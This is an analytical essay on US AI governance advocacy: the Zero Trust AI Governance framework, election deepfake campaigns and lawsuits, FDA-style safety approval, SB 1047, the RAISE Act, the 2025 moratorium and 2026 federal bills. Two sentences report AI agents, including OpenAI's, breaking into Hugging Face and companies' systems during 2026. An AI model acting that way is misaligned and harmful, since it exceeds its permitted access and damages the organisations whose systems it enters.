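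Zero Trust AI Governance treats its data rules as competition rules as much as privacy rules, because it attributes the largest companies' lead in AI mainly to the data they hold. The privacy argument is stronger, since the effect on competition could go either way. A limit on sharing data hurts a newcomer who has to buy it more than it hurts Google, which gets data directly from its users. The rules would also do little about the public web pages that supply much of the training material for chatbots.

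### Separating the cloud from AI

The most drastic proposal would prohibit dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large commercial AI products. Training and running large AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which cloud providers rent out. Zero Trust AI Governance put the cloud market at $500 billion and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell AI too, had captured it.

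Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC called this double role inherently anticompetitive. A cloud provider with its own chatbot can charge rival developers more, make them wait for scarce chips or favour its business partners. It can also tell from a customer's computing bill how fast the customer is growing. The groups therefore also wanted to ban gatekeepers from favouring their own products and from using business customers' private data to compete with them. But such rules need constant policing, whereas a cloud provider that owns no AI business has no reason to break them.

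The Zero Trust AI Governance framework cites railways, banking and telecommunications as precedents. Around 1900 several American railways owned coal mines. Independent mine owners had to ship their coal on these railways, which could overcharge their competitors or leave them short of wagons. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, but in 1909 the Supreme Court read the act narrowly and let a railway carry coal from a separate company in which it only held shares. The framework's phrase "beneficial interest" would cover such shareholdings. Since 1956, federal banking law has kept companies that own banks out of most other businesses, partly to stop a bank from denying credit to its sister company's competitors. The 1982 settlement that broke up the telephone company AT&T kept the local networks out of the long-distance business, which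 depended on their lines, until Congress lifted the restriction in 1996.

The coal comparison is good but not exact. A mine often had only one railway nearby, while an AI developer can choose among three large clouds and several smaller ones. The ban would also reach well beyond the cloud companies' own products. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. The ban would force them to sell these holdings, which helped fund the two main challengers.

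The groups also hoped that separation would slow the race to release unsafe products. This seems doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raced as hard as anyone without owning the big cloud platforms. The conflict of interest is real, though, and would be reason enough for some version of the rule, but Congress has not passed one.

### Democracy by Design

Accountable Tech's most sustained attempt to set fixed limits concerned elections. On September 27, 2023, it joined nine other organisations, including Common Cause and EPIC, in publishing recommendations for online platforms, according to Accountable Tech's *Leading Civil Society Groups Introduce Election Integrity Framework for Online Platforms* (2023). More than 50 countries were due to vote the following year. The coalition addressed companies rather than legislators, so it was again asking for self-regulation.

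The subtitle of Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2023) calls the recommendations "content-agnostic", meaning they apply regardless of what a post says. Several do, including a "circuit breaker", borrowed from stock exchanges, that briefly stops algorithms from promoting any post spreading unusually fast. Another would remove the share button after a post has been reshared several times. Meta's internal research had found that users were four times as likely to encounter a falsehood in a reshare of a reshare as in the news feed generally. Platforms would also publish their election policies in one place and open their data to researchers.

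Other recommendations depend entirely on content. The coalition asked platforms to ban AI-generated or manipulated media that falsely depict election irregularities, such as ballots being burned, or that fraudulently misrepresent what public figures said or did. It also asked them to ban political ads that AI tailors to individual voters using their personal data, and to require any political ad containing AI-generated material to disclose it.

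The design measures are closer to bright-line rules than the ban on deceptive deepfakes is. Anyone can check whether the share button disappears after the third reshare, but a moderator enforcing the ban has to decide whether a clip is false, whether it is likely to deceive and whether it is a joke. The coalition anticipated the last problem and suggested exempting clearly labelled parody.

In March 2024 Accountable Tech published scores for ten platforms. *Democracy by Design* (2024) assessed the policies in force on February 16, giving four points for a sufficient policy on each recommendation, two for a partial one and none where it found no policy. It left out recommendations that didn't apply to a platform. TikTok came first with 61.76% of the available points, followed by Facebook with 52.78% and Snapchat with 41.18%. YouTube got a third of the points and X got 22.22%, while Nextdoor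 came last with 16.67%. Only TikTok and Snapchat fully prohibited deceptive media of public figures. In Accountable Tech's *All Major Social Media Platforms Are Failing on Election Preparedness Policies* (2024), Gill said it was "past time for platforms to put democracy above profits".

The scores measure companies' written policies, and the researchers acknowledged that outsiders could not tell how Meta, for one, enforced its many policies. TikTok ranked first, even though the original recommendations had mentioned fears that the Chinese Communist Party might use TikTok's algorithm to influence elections, a danger that no written policy would reveal. The summary is also harsher than the data in one place. It says that nearly every platform with political advertising failed to prohibit targeting AI-generated advertisements at narrow groups of voters, but YouTube received full marks on that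 item.

### The election commission's answer

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to declare that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. Gill had called for the same thing that month. In a comment supporting the petition, Accountable Tech (2023) warned of hoaxes about election irregularities, deepfakes of public figures, and AI advertisements tailored to individual voters. Its examples included a faked video in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, appeared to condone police brutality. It also warned that journalists might never notice the deception if each voter saw a different deepfake.

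Most of this lay outside the law in question. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the statute prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and prohibits anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. It doesn't cover a fake video of burning ballots or a deepfake that an unconnected supporter makes for fun.

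The commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided against writing a new rule on September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. The vote was 3–1, with two abstentions, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the political consultants' trade association AAPC. The commission then voted 5–1 for an interpretive rule under which the statute is "technology neutral" and applies to AI as it does to a forged signature. The chairman stressed that this was non-binding guidance and prohibited nothing new.

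The petitioners had won the legal argument but had not obtained the rule they wanted. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen's response to the draft, co-president Robert Weissman accused the commission of preparing to "punt". His frustration is understandable, since the FEC would still judge each case separately, which does little to deter anyone in the last weeks of a campaign. But even the rule he wanted would have covered only a small share of political deepfakes.

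### No Deepfakes for Democracy

In August 2024, while the FEC was still considering the petition, Accountable Tech appealed to the platforms again through a joint letter, described in *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024). The signatories asked companies to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates, election officials and election processes, to label all political AI content, and to let researchers monitor how they enforced the rules. They exempted satire "easily recognized as manipulated media". In early October, the group launched a website for the campaign, No Deepfakes for Democracy.

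Juarez (2024), in *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes*, reported for the campaign that just over ten viral deepfakes about the US election had reached more than 140 million viewers since January. This figure measures exposure, not how many people believed what they saw, and one of the examples, a fake image of Donald Trump wading through floodwater, would have done little harm. Juarez's more interesting worry was the "liar's dividend", the chance for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump had already done this when he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to enlarge her crowds.

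### What the deepfakes did

The most thorough challenge to these warnings was *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2024 elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. A ban on political deepfakes that ignored intent would have covered both uses.

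Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, appeared seven times as often as AI fakes. They concluded that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply, because people mostly accept those that fit what they already think.

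Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database may have missed many cases, though they pointed out that other trackers had similar totals. The number of cases also doesn't show how many people saw each one. And at a few hundred dollars per fake, a thousand of them would be a real expense. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes explanations like theirs more directly. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, deepfakes did less damage in 2024 partly because people feared the consequences, which is an argument for having some rules. Still, the flood of undetectable hoaxes that Accountable Tech had warned of did not come.

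By the midterm elections of November 2026, the technology was far better and campaigns were using it openly. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, most of them pro-Republican. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that spending on such ads had reached $137 million by October, up from almost nothing in the previous cycle. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, which the political scientists Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed on the patchwork of state laws.

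The advertisements don't seem to have changed the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use the tools. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. One victory in a good year for his party doesn't rule out a small effect, which would take controlled experiments to detect. But two election cycles have passed without a clear case of a deepfake deciding a major American race.

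The group's demand for labels has held up better than its predictions. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Voters therefore can't rely on a chatbot to check a suspicious clip.

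### Deepfake laws in court

California tried to turn the bans into law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received such content could sue. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them.

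Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, sued on the day Newsom signed the law. He had made a parody advertisement in which a clone of Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire", and Newsom cited it when he signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The 40 groups' letter also used a Harris video with AI-generated audio, shared by Elon Musk, as its leading example of the threat. This was an awkward example for a campaign against fraud because the video's maker called it satire.

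Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 on October 2, 2024. Gill called the law "sensible public policy" in a statement by Accountable Tech (2024) and said that the ruling would leave bad actors free to deceive voters a month before the election. EPIC later supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), but Mendez struck the law down on August 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it. He also found that the law censored speech, and that it compelled speech by requiring satirists to label their jokes.

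AB 2655 had been struck down earlier that month after a challenge that Musk's company X had joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge in that case relied on Section 230, the liability shield for websites. California appealed in September 2025. The challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. There appears to be no appellate ruling yet. Kohls has also sued over a similar law in Minnesota.

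Some rules about election deepfakes could survive these rulings. Most state laws only require disclosure, according to The American Prospect, and a label on a paid campaign advertisement is easier to defend than a label on a comedian's video. A law that limited resharing regardless of content would also avoid the hardest constitutional test, though platforms could object that arranging a feed is a form of speech. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so X or Facebook could adopt the group's entire ban now. The strictest prohibition on deceptive political speech is therefore easiest to adopt through self-regulation, which Gill and her colleagues trusted least.

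## Making companies prove safety, and the fight over state AI laws

Bans cover only the uses that lawmakers think to name. For everything else, the third principle of Zero Trust AI Governance would require companies to prove that their systems are not harmful, both before release and continually afterwards. At present, the burden of proof falls mostly on other people. For example, a rejected job applicant has to suspect that software discriminated against her, find a lawyer and prove it, while the company holds nearly all the evidence.

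Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC took their model from drug regulation. A drug company screens thousands of compounds, tests the promising ones on animals and asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try them on people. After three phases of human trials, the FDA decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials gets that far, so the company pays for the research knowing that it will probably never sell the drug. Once a drug is approved, the company must label it, disclose its side effects and apply again before making any significant change.

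### A hiring program under the third principle

One of the framework's examples is an automated system that screens job applicants. The three groups did not work through the example, but their list of duties is specific enough to make that possible. Suppose a software company wants to sell a program that ranks applications for warehouse jobs.

Before release, the company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee and its plans for reducing them. For example, a program trained on past hiring decisions might mark down gaps in employment, which would penalise mothers and people who have been seriously ill. The company would have to test for this and show that it complied with discrimination law. It would also have to show that the program works as advertised, so that the people it ranks highly turn out to be better workers. A regulator could demand more tests, an inspection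 or changes before approving the program. A public version of the paperwork would go into a federal database.

The program would also have to provide the five protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the Biden White House published in 2022. These are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The applicant could therefore find out why the program ranked her low and ask for a person to review her case. A person would have to make the final decision anyway, because the framework bans fully automated hiring.

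After release, outside auditors with full access to the program and its data would check its effects on civil rights and privacy every year, and the public could read the results. The company would have to report serious risks quickly, offer an easy way to complain, and notify "users" that they were dealing with AI. "Users" is a poor word here because the user of a hiring program is the employer, not the applicant. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls people in the applicant's position "subjects" and warns that rules written for users can miss them. The Blueprint's notice requirement does cover applicants.

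The framework refers to regulators approving the program but names none, and it was "not necessarily a call" for an FDA for AI. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that the groups weren't endorsing a new regulator. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law at work, has no power to keep a product off the market, so Congress would have to give some agency that power. The groups may have been vague because they were suspicious of executives who proposed a new agency, but their third principle still requires an agency with much the same powers.

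### Does the drug comparison hold?

The AI Now Institute tested the comparison a year later by gathering experts on drug regulation and AI. Asked whether the country needs an FDA for AI, many of them answered "No, at least not in that exact form", but they did not reject the third principle. The institute argued that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from the product until it complies. A fine afterwards is just another cost for a company the size of Google. The FDA also greatly improved understanding of drugs by forcing companies to do research they would otherwise have skipped.

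The comparison with drugs fits general-purpose systems poorly. A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure, but a chatbot has no single intended use, and nobody can predict everything people will do with it. AI Now therefore thought FDA-style approval would work best for finished applications, such as the hiring program. Companies that make the underlying models would have to document them, including their training data, so that others could test the applications they built with them. This division makes sense for preventing discrimination, but it does less about dangers that come from the model itself, such as the ability to break into computers. For those, AI Now suggested looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

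*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving the most capable models, borrows from aviation instead. Before training a large model, a company would need permission and would have to submit its security measures and an estimate of what the model would be able to do. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only if it passed. Starting this early helps because a check at the point of sale, which the drug comparison suggests, does nothing about a model that causes harm while its maker is still testing it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

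Another difficulty is that nobody can prove a system harmless. Tests can show only that the testers found no harm, and *Certified Safe* lists designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its plan. Taken literally, the third principle would keep almost everything off the market. Drug regulation is less strict. The FDA approves chemotherapy, which is poisonous, because the benefits outweigh the harm. Since 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, drug makers have had to prove that their products are effective as well as safe.

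AI Now wanted AI companies to supply the same kind of evidence, since regulators can't weigh benefits against harms if they know only about the harms. Weighing the two is a better standard than "not harmful", and it would be fairly easy to apply to the hiring program. For a chatbot, someone would have to weigh help with homework against help with fraud, which is largely a political judgement.

Like mandatory testing, approval tends to favour large companies. AI Now quoted the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called such proposals a "recipe for technological stagnation", and conceded that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition between drug makers. It also worried about the regulator's independence. Industry fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work, and Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner.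 An AI regulator might also have to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft while judging their products.

*Certified Safe* would spare small companies by exempting any model trained with less than a set amount of computation. This suits catastrophic risks, which come mainly from models that already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024. But it would also exempt the hiring program, which could unfairly turn away thousands of people while using little computing power. AI Now objected to such thresholds because the risk depends heavily on where people use a system. The framework instead matched the tests to the product. A start-up selling hiring software would still have to pay for its evidence, which seems fair when the software helps decide who gets a job, but the expense would put some start-ups out of business.

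### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Congress did not take up the idea, so Accountable Tech supported versions of it in the states. California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators. Developers would not have needed a regulator's approval before release.

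Accountable Tech campaigned for the bill alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and recruited the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. He said it would burden large models used for harmless work, leave out small ones used for risky decisions, and give the public a false sense of security.

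Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in a statement quoted in Accountable Tech's *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs, models to ‘flourish’* (2024). She had some grounds for saying so, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. But Newsom's objection was close to the one AI Now had made to computing thresholds a month earlier. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which left California without a law of this kind for another year.

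SB 1047 was also an odd cause for a group that had been suspicious of talk about catastrophe. In 2023 Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC had accused industry leaders of playing up the risk of human extinction to delay accountability for existing harms, such as discrimination and scams. Yet under their third principle they cited "existential risk" as a reason to regulate AI as strictly as drugs. The two positions are compatible if the groups objected to using a distant danger as an excuse to wait, because SB 1047 would have imposed duties almost at once. But the bill would not have addressed discrimination against job applicants.

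New York's RAISE Act had a similar purpose. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Gill urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Hochul signed it that December, after Accountable Tech had announced its closure, but only once legislators had agreed to weaken the bill. The original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law resembles SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September and which was milder than its predecessor, SB 1047. From January 2027, large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

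These laws require disclosure rather than proof of safety. A company could comply by publishing a plan with lax limits and keeping to it. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, which it could not do under the voluntary commitments of 2023.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, which threatened even laws like these. Senate rules keep provisions with little effect on spending or taxes out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In early June Accountable Tech organised a petition against the moratorium with Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards.

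The Markup reported that a later version cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reportedly reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. But by the end of the day she was leading the effort to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate struck it from the bill 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1.

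In a statement by Accountable Tech (2025), Gill said Congress had failed to pass even basic safeguards and was now trying to stop states from protecting people against algorithmic discrimination and invasive surveillance. She called the moratorium a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for technology companies and "anti-democratic". Her first argument is the strongest, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The charge that it was anti-democratic is weaker, since voters also elect Congress, which the Constitution allows to override state law.

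Accountable Tech was a small part of the successful campaign against the moratorium. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and California's attorney general all opposed it too. Winters, who had by then moved to the Consumer Federation of America, credited pressure from this wide range of groups. A handful of Republican senators decided the outcome, because their party had a narrow majority and every Democrat was opposed. The final count was higher than the real opposition, because the moratorium's supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. Gill said the fight was "far from over", and it did continue.

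### One national standard or fifty

The case for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is stronger than the moratorium made it seem. A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. Keeping track of fifty sets of rules is also harder for small companies than for Google. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued in March 2026 that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

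The drug comparison also supports federal preemption of state AI laws. A company with FDA approval can sell its drug across the country without applying to each state. But that approval requires extensive FDA review, and AI Now noted that patients and states can still sue when a drug causes harm. Preemption is easiest to defend for the training and testing of large models, if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state laws they replace. It makes less sense for uses such as hiring, where employers already deal with employment laws that vary by state.

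Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but dropped it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quoted a press release in which ARI credited state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

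In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal duties for developers in return for a three-year override of state laws on model development. State laws on the use of AI would have survived, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override could have applied to three state laws on developers of the most advanced models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, ARI's president, said in a report carried by ArcaMax that the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". The bill also drew opposition from industry and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

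On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption of state laws. Under the act, a new under secretary of commerce would license outside organisations to verify companies' safety work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

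Gill's former allies answered in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations before deployment, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Design It For Us, to which Accountable Tech had handed its work, also signed. The letter warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Gill's group had been suspicious of such language three years earlier, but the danger had become less abstract by the time of the letter, because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer.

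### Approval before release

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that come much closer to the third principle. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a company must do |
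|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it |

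The MONITOR Act is the closest match, since a company that could not satisfy the regulator could not release its model. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the drug comparison leaves out, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Its use of government evaluators also avoids the conflict of interest that the framework criticizes in auditors hired by the companies they inspect. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in AI. All three bills concern the most advanced models, so a company selling a small hiring program would still not have to prove it safe before release.

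Some of this is already happening without a statute. Trump's June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that his administration's "voluntary" reviews amount to licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the government's current approach. They also reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Unlike a licensing law, these demands depend on who is president.

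Legislators have little time to pass any of the three bills. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a bill that leaves state laws in place. But they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.
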